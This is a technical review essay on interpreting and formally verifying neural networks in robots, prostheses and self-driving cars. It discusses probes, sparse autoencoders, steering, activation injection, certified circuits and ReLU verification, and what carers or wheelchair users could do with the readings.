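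The instruction still matters in some situations. When the instruction was empty, π0.5's success rate fell from 92.6% to 5.8% on tasks where the same scene allowed several goals, and from 91.0% to 31.6% on tasks where the objects suggested what to do. On those easier tasks, a VLA called OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 96% of the time without an instruction, while another, SmolVLA, never succeeded. The probes were about equally accurate on all these models, so probe accuracy did not indicate how much each model relied on language.

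A stricter test is to delete the probe's direction from the activations and run the robot again. When Grant and colleagues did this with probes for π0.5's movement commands, the robot failed its tasks. The network evidently depends on something along those directions, although the deletion may also have removed other information stored there.

### Letting a sparse autoencoder choose the features

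A probe finds only what a researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead builds its own list of features:

z = TopK(W(h − b)), ĥ = Wᵀz + b

The matrix W compares the activations with thousands of learned directions. TopK keeps the strongest matches (64 in Grant and colleagues' work) and sets the rest to zero. The second equation adds the chosen directions together to rebuild the activations. Training reduces the difference between h and ĥ. For π0.5's action expert, h has 1,024 numbers and z has at least 4,096, nearly all of them zero at any moment.

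Features have no names after training, so researchers name them by checking, for example, which ones are more active when the robot opens something. Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 SAEs and linked their features to 79 concepts, including "open", "push" and "bowl". In π0.5, one feature perfectly separated the two tasks that involved opening from the eight that did not. But with only ten tasks and thousands of candidate features, a perfect match is not hard to find, and this feature may respond to something else that the two tasks share.

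Switching a feature off is a better test. Depending on the model, this made no difference to success in 28% to 92% of concept and task combinations. Grant and colleagues suggest that the networks store the same concept in several features, so the others can compensate. If so, a feature with a convincing name may be unnecessary for the behaviour its name describes.

An SAE can also reproduce activations accurately and still ruin the robot's performance. The action expert in π0.5 has a separate list of activations for each of its 50 planned movements. One type of SAE averages the 50 lists, reconstructs the average and uses the result for all 50 movements. The reconstruction had an R² above 0.95, but substituting it for the original activations cut π0.5's success rate from 89.9% to 3.3%. An SAE that reconstructed each list separately kept the rate at 81.3%. Averaging erased the differences between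 the lists, which distinguish reaching for an object from gripping it and letting go.

The damage depends on the model. SmolVLA did equally well with both types of SAE, while X-VLA did better with the averaging type, at 80% against 51%. The damage also depends on how researchers put the SAE's output back into the model. In small tests on three other VLAs, most or all of the loss disappeared when Grant and colleagues kept the original activations and added only the SAE's edit to them. They did not try this on π0.5.

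### Clamping neurons in OpenVLA and π0

SAEs need a lot of training data, which is scarce in robotics. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, therefore worked with single neurons. Each layer of a VLA contains a feed-forward block whose output is a weighted sum:

FFN(x) = f₁(x)w₁ + f₂(x)w₂ + …

Here, fᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i, and wᵢ is a fixed list of numbers that the neuron adds to the residual stream. This list has the same format as the network's final output, so researchers can look up which words it makes more likely. One neuron in the VLA π0 promotes "tough", "strength" and "strong", and another promotes first names such as "javier". The finished robot model outputs only movements, so these words are left over from its earlier training on text and images.

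Häon and colleagues point out that in many large models a meaningful direction lines up with a single neuron. Interpretability researchers had long assumed that most neurons mix unrelated concepts, which was a main reason for building SAEs. Häon's team checked ten random neurons per layer in π0 and in the vision-language model it was built from. They found recognisable word patterns at similar rates in both, so training on movement had not erased these patterns.

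To test whether the words associated with neurons relate to movement, Häon and colleagues clamped groups of 10 or 20 neurons in OpenVLA, fixing their activations at a chosen value regardless of input, while the model attempted ten household tasks in simulation. The gripper moved 27.73% further on average with "fast" neurons clamped than with "slow" ones. Clamping "up" neurons from the first half of the network had almost no effect, but clamping those from the second half moved the gripper nearly as far as clamping a group drawn from all layers.

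The team then used a version of π0 to control a real UR5 arm while clamping six neurons at a time. When the arm carried a toy penguin to a basket, clamping "low" neurons gave the lowest paths over ten trials. When it carried a toy seal to a plate, clamping "slow" neurons gave the smallest movements per step. Clamping "high" or "fast" neurons made little difference, possibly because the arm already moved high and fast. Clamping six random neurons also had little effect, and adding words such as "low" to the instruction worked less well than clamping.

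The speed result is limited because the clamped network never drove the arm in that test. At each step, the software calculated the clamped movements but carried out only the unclamped ones, so that every version received the same camera images. The clamped network proposed slower movements, but the test does not show how the arm would have moved under its control, since small changes can build up in a closed loop, as they did in Shim and colleagues' prosthesis.

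Clamping shows that a neuron can influence movement, but not that the network normally uses it that way, because the clamped value may be far outside the usual range. The labels also need care, because Häon and colleagues found their "slow" neurons by searching for the words "slow" and "safe", and their "fast" neurons by searching for "fast" and "risk". A fork that leaves the user's mouth slowly is not safer if the user is starting to choke. The researchers warn that a group of neurons can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

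### Steering from successes and failures

Steering can also add a direction to the activations instead of fixing a few of them. Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboIRS*, found useful directions without giving them names. For each task, they recorded up to ten successful and ten failed attempts and trained a linear classifier to tell the activations apart. They then used the classifier's weights as the direction v:

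r′ = r ± α (‖r‖ / ‖v‖) v

Here, r is the list of activations for one planned movement, and α sets the length of the added vector. At α = 0.1, that vector is a tenth as long as r.

The researchers tested π0.5 on 15 simulated tasks with unfamiliar backgrounds or object positions. Steering raised its average success rate from 44.4% to 66.2%, while steering in a random direction gave 44.0%. With steering, a real arm removed a memory module from a computer in 22 of 50 trials, up from 12, and pulled out a USB connector in 16 of 50, up from 6.

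In five of the twelve simulated tasks that improved, and in both real ones, the improvement came from adding the direction v, even though v points towards activations that the classifier associates with failure. Lei and colleagues had expected that this might happen and used trials to choose between adding and subtracting v. They suggest that success may require a certain amount of some internal quantity, so too much or too little of it can impair performance. They also point out that a direction can predict an outcome without causing it.

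A direction that helps in one situation can do harm in another. One direction helped π0.5 pick up alphabet soup after the objects had swapped places. On the same task with a changed background, it lowered the success rate from about 59% without steering to 46%. The robot usually confused the soup with butter in the first situation and with salad dressing in the second.

This method would be difficult to use on a feeding arm. Lei and colleagues first collected failures, then ran 20 trials at each of five strengths for every simulated task. Collecting failures with a fork at a person's mouth would be irresponsible, so the data would have to come from a simulator or a dummy head.

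### Copying activations from one task into another

Activation injection replaces a large part of the computation at once. Researchers record the activations H during task A, then copy them into the same layers while the robot attempts task B:

H_B(t) ← H_A(t) at every time step t

The cameras still show task B, and everything after the chosen layers runs as usual. Grant and colleagues wanted to know whether the copied activations represent a task, such as "pick up the cup", or a movement to a fixed place. The robot should look for the cup in the new scene if they represent the task, and repeat the old path if they represent the movement.

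They compared the direction of each movement with the movements recorded for both tasks and counted an override when it was closer to those for task A. Their main figure excludes steps where the direction was almost equally close to both tasks, which makes a large difference for some models.

| Model | Episodes | Override rate, near-ties left out | Override rate, near-ties included |
|---|---|---|---|
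| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 52.8% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7% |

For X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, the last column also uses a different measure, the gripper's direction of travel, and covers fewer episodes. Only the π0.5 result is equally strong on both counts. SmolVLA's lower rate may partly reflect a weaker intervention, because its software let the researchers replace only part of each layer's output. SmolVLA's override rate also depended on where they injected, at 78.6% for the action expert and 25.6% for the vision-language part.

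Injecting a random vector of the same size into the same layers of π0.5 produced an override rate of 50%, the rate expected by chance. The effect therefore depends on the content of the copied activations, not just on disturbing the network. In a smaller test, an equal blend of copied and live activations was enough to redirect 34 of 35 episodes.

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real UR10e arm. When they injected activations from a block-stacking task while the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl, the arm went to the blocks in all 26 trials. In the opposite direction, it completed the switch in 18 of 26 trials, and most of the failures occurred because it didn't grip the toy. Without injection, the switch never happened. The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. In all 50 trials, the gripper still closed and released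 at the recorded position, either on empty air or on a different block that was there.

The paper concludes that π0.5 has learned movements tied to fixed coordinates. The injection results support that conclusion less than they appear to, because the copied activations came from the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, and very little computation happens after them. π0.5 builds its movements from random noise, and the paper reports that when the noise matches the recording's, the output is exactly the recorded movement. The experiment in effect replays that movement, which would return the arm to the old position whether or not the network normally tracks objects. Without injection, the same arm reached for the object in its new place.

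Tests of ordinary behaviour give better evidence that a model relies on fixed coordinates. In one benchmark the paper cites, moving the objects cut π0.5's success rate from 92–98% to 8–38%. A feeding arm with this fault might carry the fork to where the mouth usually was during training.

A gentler edit gives clearer evidence of where π0.5 represents its goal. When Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words, the robot completed the chosen task in only 12 of 150 trials. When they then added one direction to an early layer of the vision-language part, the robot succeeded in 113 of 150. It succeeded in 6 trials with a random direction, 2 with a direction from another task, and 139 with the true instruction. Similar edits worked on four of the five VLAs. No trial included a competing instruction, so the test doesn't show whether the edit could override a user's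 instruction.

### Which words change the movement

Copying a single layer at a time can show where an instruction takes effect. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, did this with π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a newer version of the NVIDIA model. They changed the instruction in a controlled way, copied the activations for the original instruction back into one layer ℓ, and calculated

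effect(ℓ) = M(with layer ℓ restored) − M(with the changed instruction)

where M is the error compared with a recorded demonstration. A large effect means that the layer carries information from the instruction that influences the movement.

The changes to the instructions included synonyms, more general words ("fruit" for "apple"), reversed directions ("left" for "right"), names of objects missing from the scene, and an empty instruction. Reversed directions had the largest estimated effects in the early layers of both models. In GR00T N1.7, naming a missing object had about as little effect as using a synonym. If that carries over to behaviour, a home robot might fetch the usual cup when its user asks for something that isn't on the table.

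The result for π0.5 is much less certain. Restoring every layer separately takes a lot of computing, so the study mostly used an estimate based on gradients and checked it against the full calculation for some layers. The correlation between the two was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 for π0.5, and for reversed directions in π0.5 the estimate had the wrong sign. The study also used only recorded data, so it can show that a word influences the proposed movement, but not that the robot would act on the word correctly.

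### Phases in simulated walking

A walking policy receives no instructions, and its most natural internal variable would be the phase of the stride. Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, looked for phases in a network trained to make a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah go as fast as possible. They sorted 5,000 moments of running into groups with similar postures and speeds, and chose the number of groups that made the next group most predictable. Their measure of unpredictability was

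H = −Σᵢ pᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ

where pᵢ is the share of moments in group i, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that group j comes next. H is zero if every group always has the same successor.

This gave ten groups that people can recognise, such as landing on the front leg or leaning back before a jump. The runner usually passed through them in a fixed order, but the order branched after one airborne phase. Of the 546 moments in that phase, 276 led straight into a new stride and 244 led into a longer recovery with an extra landing. Fitting a simple model of the network's torques to each branch showed that the speed at which the body pitched forwards or backwards influenced the torques more before a recovery than before a new stride.

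H is also low when the runner stays in one large group for a long time, which is a weakness of the method. A second paper by the same researchers, *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies* (2026), corrects for this and adds two more simulated robots. Its new score is 1 when the robot changes group at every time step and each group always leads to the same next group. HalfCheetah scored 0.85 and a four-legged robot called Ant scored 0.46. Walker2D, whose body is most like a walking person's, scored only 0.02, partly because it stays in the same group for many time steps.

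Neither paper examined the network's activations. The researchers grouped the robot's postures and movements, but any body that runs will repeat its postures, whatever its controller computes. The phases usefully describe behaviour, but testing whether the network represents them would require training a probe on its hidden units and then altering any representation the probe finds.

### Attribution in exoskeletons and prostheses

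Research on assistive devices has mostly examined which inputs matter. The usual method is SHAP, which divides a network's output among its inputs, and researchers have applied it to networks that recognise terrain for exoskeletons. SHAP measures how much the output changes when an input becomes available, averaged over every order in which the inputs could arrive. With two inputs, the share of the first is

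φ₁ = ½[v(1) − v(none)] + ½[v(1, 2) − v(2)]

where v is the network's average output when it has only the inputs in brackets.

Suppose an exoskeleton's network estimates the probability that the wearer is on stairs. With no sensor readings, the average estimate is 0.2. The estimate rises to 0.5 with the thigh angle alone, 0.3 with the pressure under the foot alone, and 0.9 with both. The thigh angle's share is ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.45, and the pressure's share is ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.25. The two shares add up to 0.7, the full rise from 0.2 to 0.9.

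An engineer can use these shares to decide which sensors to keep, or to notice that a network depends on one that often slips out of place. The calculation has a drawback when sensors are closely related. To imitate a missing reading, the software usually fills in values from other moments, so it can combine a thigh angle from stairs with a foot pressure from level ground, which the network may never have received together in training.

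SHAP also uses only the network's inputs and outputs. Two networks get the same SHAP values if their outputs match on every input used in the calculation, even if one calculates the slope of the ground as an intermediate step and the other has memorised typical strides. Probes and interventions on activations could distinguish the two. The difference matters when the wearer reaches an unusual staircase, where the network that calculates the slope is more likely to work.

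Shim and colleagues' analysis of the powered prosthesis also used input attribution, so it could not show which part of the network caused the fault at the knee. That network is far smaller than a VLA, so probes and clamping would be comparatively easy to try on it.

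## How far can a reading of a network's internals be trusted?

If a researcher fits a probe to the prosthesis's network and recovers the slope of the ground almost exactly, this shows only that a probe can decode the slope from the activations. The network may not use the slope when it calculates the torque. The probe may be wrong on a staircase unlike any in its data. Even if the probe is right, displaying the slope on a screen may not help the wearer or a therapist do anything better. Each of these points needs its own test, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

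### A distance that the arm ignores

Take a simplified feeding arm whose user always sits with their mouth 45 cm from the fork's starting point. The fork travels at 10 cm per second. The latent vector has two numbers: h₁ is the distance to the mouth in centimetres, which the encoder calculates from the camera image, and h₂ is the number of seconds since the fork set off. Training has produced this policy:

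speed = 10 cm/s while h₂ < 4, then 0

At every meal so far, the fork has stopped 5 cm from the mouth, and a probe that outputs h₁ has given the distance perfectly. But the policy uses elapsed time, h₂, to decide when to stop. If an engineer overwrites h₁ with 5 halfway through the movement, the fork keeps moving, but if the engineer overwrites h₂ with 4, it stops. One day the user sits 10 cm closer. The fork passes the 5 cm limit after three seconds and reaches the mouth half a second later, even though the probe gives the correct distance throughout.

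A different probe, 45 − 10h₂, would have scored just as well on the earlier meals, but with the user in the new position it gives 15 cm when the true distance is 5 cm. Testing on ordinary meals cannot distinguish the two probes, because time and distance always changed together. The probe on h₁ does not explain the arm's movement, but it would work well as an alarm.

### Decodable but apparently unused

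*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes such unused information as "leftover" from earlier processing. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, found a likely case in π0.5. They trained a linear probe to estimate the share of a task's time that remained, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. On simulated tasks the probe had an R² of 0.95. The researchers then tried to move the robot ahead in its task by editing the activations z along the probe's weights w:

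z̃ = z + (Δ / ‖w‖²) w

This edit changes the probe's output by exactly Δ. In the test, Δ was a fifth of the task, and the edit was made in the first layer of the language network. Probes on later layers showed no change, and the proposed movements did not come to resemble those from the later moment. The test covered only one direction, one layer and one strength, so π0.5 may still use progress in a form that the edit missed.

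The same probe hardly reacted when Bhardwaj and colleagues changed "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate". They retrained it on a deeper layer to indicate no progress whenever the instruction named the wrong object. The new probe responded to the instruction, but its R² on ordinary runs fell to 0.33. When they swapped the named fruit in ten episodes and let the robot act, it reached for the original fruit every time. The first probe therefore tracked the robot's actual behaviour more accurately, but a carer would probably want the second, which was better at detecting whether the robot was doing what the user asked.

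Language models provide cleaner measurements. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) split a probe for whether a statement is true into sparse-autoencoder features. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Across five repeats, removing features on both lists flipped 10.5% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that were only on the probe's list flipped 5.9%, and removing random features flipped 1.0%. The probe's direction therefore contained some features that strongly affected the model's answers and many that affected them less.

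Probes can also miss information that a network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in image networks that count objects, probes recovered little of the count from some middle-layer activations, even though replacing those activations changed the network's answer. So even if a linear probe cannot recover the distance to the mouth, the arm may still use that distance.

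### When the reading itself goes wrong

Probes are trained models, so they can also fail on inputs unlike their training data. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), one probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed. The raw score could not distinguish a deterioration in the network's representation from new data that contained less information about the quantity being predicted. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that language-model probes trained on one kind of text did badly on another, but fresh probes trained on the new text did well. The information was still there, but its relation to the activations had changed. Retraining the probe would fix this, but it requires labelled data from the new situation, which a robot would not have the first time a user eats an unusual meal.

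R² can fall below 0, so the drop in a probe's accuracy can be far worse than a 0-to-1 scale would suggest. R² is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the true values. If the distance to the mouth varies with a standard deviation of 5 cm and the probe is consistently 10 cm off, R² = 1 − 100/25 = −3. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026), which probes robot models for the positions of the object and the wrist, reports any score below −1 as −1. With the same 5 cm standard deviation, a reported score of −1 could mean a typical error of 7 cm or of a metre.

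### Proving that a stand-in matches the network

With an SAE, researchers usually read a second network that stands in for part of the first. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked how far the two can diverge. They studied SAEs and a related tool, the transcoder, which imitates the output of a feed-forward block. A transcoder TC is δ-equivalent to the block MLP on a set 𝓗 of activations if

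‖MLP(H) − TC(H)‖∞ ≤ δ for every H in 𝓗

The symbol ‖·‖∞ means the largest difference in any single number. For an SAE, the comparison is between H and its reconstruction.

The words "for every" make this much stricter than an average over test data. Suppose a one-number block computes max(0, x) and its stand-in computes 0.5x + 0.5. Both give 0 at x = −1 and 1 at x = 1, so a test at only those two points shows no error. But at x = 0 the block gives 0 and the stand-in gives 0.5. This is the largest difference between them on the interval from −1 to 1, so the stand-in is 0.5-equivalent there, and no smaller bound holds.

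Ladner and Althoff look for such gaps in real models by joining the block and its stand-in into one difference network, which gives both the same input and subtracts one output from the other. They pass this network to a verifier, a program that calculates guaranteed bounds on a network's output over a set of inputs. A search then finds the smallest δ for which the verifier can prove that every output lies between −δ and δ. A separate search for inputs that make the two outputs differ widely gives a lower limit, so the largest true difference lies between that limit and δ.

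The researchers first measured how stable the readings were when a sentence was reworded without changing its meaning. In an extreme case, the strongest features for a request about cultivating a pathogen switched to features about workplace culture. In the sparse autoencoder (SAE) used as a stand-in for GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym kept about 11 of the 20 strongest features on average across all layers, and a full rewording kept about 5. The other stand-ins, which covered GPT-2 and models from four other families, were more stable, keeping about 13 to 18 features after a synonym and 7 to 14 after a full rewording. Paraphrase can therefore replace most of the strongest features, but in most of these models changing one word was not enough.

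The proofs covered mainly GPT-2, a small and old language model. In GPT-2's first layer, the SAE was δ-equivalent for some δ below 1. This bound is looser than it sounds, because rewording a sentence can shift the model's own activations by a similar amount. The gap grew in later layers. When Ladner and Althoff retrained the SAE for layer 6 with a penalty on the provable error, the certified bound fell by about 90% and the SAE used fewer features. Even then, they could prove that only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features would persist under every variation in the set.

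Some of that instability may accurately reflect instability in the model itself. GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the synonym swaps, and a faithful stand-in should change its features when the model changes its computation. Stability alone would be a poor goal, since a stand-in that always showed the same harmless features would be perfectly stable. The coverage may also be incomplete, because the sets came from activations sampled at each layer and nobody has proved that they contain the effect of every allowed paraphrase.

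All of this concerns text. For a feeding arm, the set would have to describe changes in lighting, food and head position. Converting δ into a limit on movement error would also require a bound on how much the later layers can amplify an activation error. For example, if they could turn an activation error into a speed error, in centimetres per second, at most three times as large, δ = 0.5 would allow a speed error of up to 1.5 cm per second.

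### Circuits with guarantees

Whereas a stand-in approximates part of the network, a circuit is a subset of the network's own neurons or filters that may be enough to produce some behaviour. Researchers test a circuit by patching, which means fixing the rest of the network at chosen values while the circuit runs. They usually do this for a sample of inputs, but Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a verifier to check entire continuous regions.

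The first guarantee, input robustness, means that the circuit's output stays within δ of the full network's for every input in the region, with the components outside the circuit fixed at stated values. Robust patching requires the circuit's output to stay within δ of the full network's on its reference inputs when those components take any values that inputs in the region could produce.

People also want a circuit to be small, and "small" turns out to be slippery. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Its six components compute

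v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₆ = 0

and the output is the XOR of all six, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Repeated terms cancel, so the output is always x₂. In the circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃}, removing any one component gives wrong answers, which makes all three look essential. But removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which is correct by itself. The paper therefore defines four grades of minimality. The weakest requires at least one indispensable component, and the strongest requires that no smaller faithful circuit exists anywhere in the network.

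In the toy network, the pair {v₂, v₄} also gives x₂, and both members are needed. Someone who found that pair would report that the network combines x₁ with a comparison of the two inputs, while someone who found {v₁} would report that it copies x₂ and ignores x₁. Both circuits are faithful, so a certificate that a circuit suffices does not show that it is the only account of how the network gets its answer.

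In the experiments on input robustness, ordinary sampling produced circuits that looked faithful, but most of them were not. The certified circuits all remained faithful throughout the input region and were only slightly larger.

| Image data | Sampled circuits that held | Average size, sampled | Average size, certified | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 16.5 filters | 19.2 filters | 50 minutes |
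| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 neurons | 15.8 neurons | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 filters | 29.6 filters | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 9.5% | 5.8 filters | 6.8 filters | 3 minutes |

These are small vision networks from standard verification benchmarks, and each region covers only small variations of given images. Certifying robust patching took up to an hour and a half per circuit. Such methods might work on the prosthesis network, which has 64 filters per layer, but they can't handle π0.5, which has nearly three billion weights.

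### Named concepts in a self-driving car

Neither set of proofs involved a person who had to act on the reading. The best evidence on how people use such readings comes from self-driving cars. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in September 2026) describes the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net. CW-Net sits in the middle of an existing neural planner, the part of the car's software that chooses a path. It converts the planner's internal activations into named concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The final stage of the planner uses those concepts to choose the trajectory, while a display shows them to the driver.

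According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the team trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled scenes and trained it to copy the planner's driving decisions. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026) puts the difference in driving performance against leading planners at under 1%. Tomov is one of the researchers and works for Motional, whose car the team used.

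The claim that the concepts cause the driving depends on how the network is connected. If the final stage receives only the concept scores, its output must follow from their values, which is an advantage over a probe. This doesn't guarantee that each score represents only the concept it is named after. As in any concept bottleneck, a score can carry other information, and the final stage may respond to that. The explanation also applies only to the car with CW-Net installed, because the original planner may have reached the same decisions in a different way.

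The researchers also tested causes on the road by changing the scene. The car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the operator blamed the cone. The researchers removed the cone and the car still stopped, which ruled out the operator's explanation. During that stop, CW-Net indicated a stopped vehicle that did not exist. A direct test of CW-Net's explanation would be to hold "approaching stopped vehicle" at zero and see whether the car drove on.

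A second case involved a cyclist. The car always stopped in time, so the safety driver assumed that the planner had reacted to the bicycle. But an expected concept was missing from CW-Net's display, which suggested that it had not, and the driver became more careful. Later analysis confirmed that the planner's path would have led to a collision and that a backup braking system had stopped the car. A display of the planner's concepts cannot explain a stop triggered by another component.

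Those tests used an experienced safety driver on a private track and on roads around Las Vegas. MIT News also reports larger online simulation studies with non-experts, based on real driving situations from Las Vegas. CW-Net's explanations made these participants significantly better at predicting what the car would do.

According to MIT News, the large set of labelled scenes lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately. However, those labels describe what is on the street, and the display is supposed to show what the planner is responding to. If the planner brakes for a vehicle that isn't there, "approaching stopped vehicle" describes the planner correctly even though the road is empty. A driver who sees the empty road cannot tell whether the planner or the concept classifier made the mistake.

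According to Tomov, the planner in the road tests was an earlier, experimental version with notable gaps, so a display might reveal less about a better planner. A correct explanation can also come too late. According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* (2026), researchers have yet to show that the insight arrives early enough for a driver to intervene reliably.

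### What a wheelchair user or carer could do with it

The user of an assistive robot would have even less time to react. When a fork is 15 cm from the face and approaching at 10 cm per second, the user has one second to read a message, understand it and stop the arm before the fork passes the 5 cm limit. The user is also looking at the food. A safety driver has training, a brake pedal and no other task, whereas a wheelchair user with limited arm movement may need the joystick hand both to steer and to reach the stop button. Walker (2025) warns in *Making Robot Behaviors Automatically Transparent* that a robot that distracts people with badly timed alerts is a hazard, and that poor transparency can be worse than none.

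Walker tested a kind of transparency that doesn't require reading a network's internals. People steered a simulated robot arm to stack blocks, and a translucent "ghost" gripper showed where the arm would go if they accepted its help. In one version, the preview followed wherever the person pointed the gripper. In another, the software guessed the goal from the person's recent movements. With pointing, people failed less often when picking up blocks, and they rated their control over the suggestions at 4.70 on a seven-point scale, against 3.44 with guessing. There was no clear evidence that they understood the system better, because their ratings of understanding were 4.62 with pointing and 4.29 with guessing, a difference that could easily be chance.

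The 20 participants had an average age of 25, and many were roboticists. Studies commonly share the weakness of testing people who are not the intended users. The wheelchair study *CoNav Chair* (2025) tested shared control on 21 people without impairments. *Evaluating Assistive Technologies on a Trade Fair* (2024) tested intended users, 24 wheelchair users with limited arm mobility. Their abilities varied so much that the team often had to adjust the equipment on the spot. Understanding and acceptance of the control rose as people used it, which suggests that practice may provide some of the benefit that researchers hope to get from explanations.

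A carer washing up across the room can't watch a list of concepts, but could respond to a single alarm that the arm has stalled or is not doing what the user asked. A technician who investigates afterwards has time to examine probes, features and circuits. Walker also built tools that condense long recordings of robot failures for such reviewers, and user studies indicated that these help people find and diagnose faults. On present evidence, investigating failures afterwards is the safest use of an imperfect reading, because the technician can check the reading against the recording before changing anything.

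Better readings of a robot's internals, or better proofs about them, won't automatically lead people to rely on it. Salehi Fathabadi, in *The Trust-Safety Divide*, argues that formal proofs of safety rarely lead to trust because hardly anyone outside the field can follow them. In one of the paper's examples, a train controller is proven never to cause collisions, but operators who can't see why it acts may override it and make the railway less safe. The paper proposes formally defining trustworthy behaviour as explainable to the particular user, predictable in the task and safe in the context, and then verifying all three properties. It names assistive robots as a test case.

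The diagnosis is plausible, but the paper presents no new data, and its survey figures concern businesses using AI in general. The proposal also depends on a definition of "explainable" that holds for one user and that a machine can check. The ratings in Walker's study suggest that such a definition will be hard to write. More trust is not always better, since the safety driver in the cyclist case became safer by trusting the planner less. A study of explanations for a powered wheelchair should therefore count how often users stop the chair when it is about to fail, and how often they stop it unnecessarily.

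## What can be proved about a neural network on its own?

After training, a network's weights are fixed, so the network is a long but ordinary formula. A verifier tries to prove a statement about this formula's output for every input in a stated set. The proof doesn't involve the motors, the leg or the wearer, which makes it the simplest guarantee available for a learned controller.

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the problem as

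for every x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

The statement to be proved about a network f is that every input satisfying a condition P gives an output satisfying a condition Q. For a powered prosthesis, P could confine each sensor reading to the range the sensor can produce, and Q could require the torque command to stay below a limit. A single input that satisfies P but breaks Q disproves the statement, and anyone can check such a counterexample by running the network on it.

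*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes α,β-CROWN, a widely used verifier that returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never returns "verified" for a false statement. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the statement is true. Soundness matters more for safety, because an unsound verifier could lead to a faulty controller being used on someone's leg, while an incomplete one may waste an engineer's time.

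### Bounding a small torque command by hand

Many verifiers specialise in networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes max(0, z), so it passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Take a tiny controller with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and the torque command

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Suppose the torque must never exceed 1.5. The quickest way to check this is to carry ranges through the formula. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs a number between 0 and 1, and their sum is at most 2. That bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit, because it is calculated as if both ReLUs could output 1 at once. The first outputs 1 only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the second only when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1.

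Splitting the problem into two cases removes the impossible combination. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU outputs 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, the first outputs 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the limit of 1.5 holds. If the limit were 0.8, the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 would be a counterexample.

*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls a ReLU unstable when its input can be either negative or positive, as it can for both ReLUs here. A stable ReLU either always outputs zero or always passes its input on, so it needs no split.

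A third method, linear relaxation, bounds each unstable ReLU above and below with straight lines. When z = x₁ − x₂ is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2 and ReLU(−z) is at most (−z + 1)/2. Adding these two bounds cancels z and gives y ≤ 1. This proves the limit without splitting, because the lines preserve the connection between the two ReLUs, which is lost when only ranges are used.

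Straight lines are not always enough. Two ReLUs can also form a limiter,

y = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 0.5)

which follows z upwards from 0 and levels off at 0.5. For z between −1 and 1, ranges give y ≤ 1. The best pair of lines gives (z + 1)/2 − (z − 0.5)/2 = 0.75, so a limit of 0.6 remains unproved. Splitting at z = 0 settles it. For negative z both ReLUs output 0. For positive z the first outputs z and the second outputs at least z − 0.5, so y is at most 0.5.

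Modern verifiers combine these steps in a procedure called branch and bound, which computes bounds with straight lines, splits any undecided case, and repeats. Ranges and lines alone are sound but incomplete. Splitting makes the method complete for ReLU networks, since a network is exactly linear once every ReLU's state is known. Li and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor.

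### Why some proofs take too long

Each split doubles the number of cases, so k unstable ReLUs can produce up to 2ᵏ cases. For a network with 96 ReLUs, the worst case is about 8 × 10²⁸ cases. Verifiers usually need far fewer, because one split often tightens the ranges enough to make other ReLUs stable.

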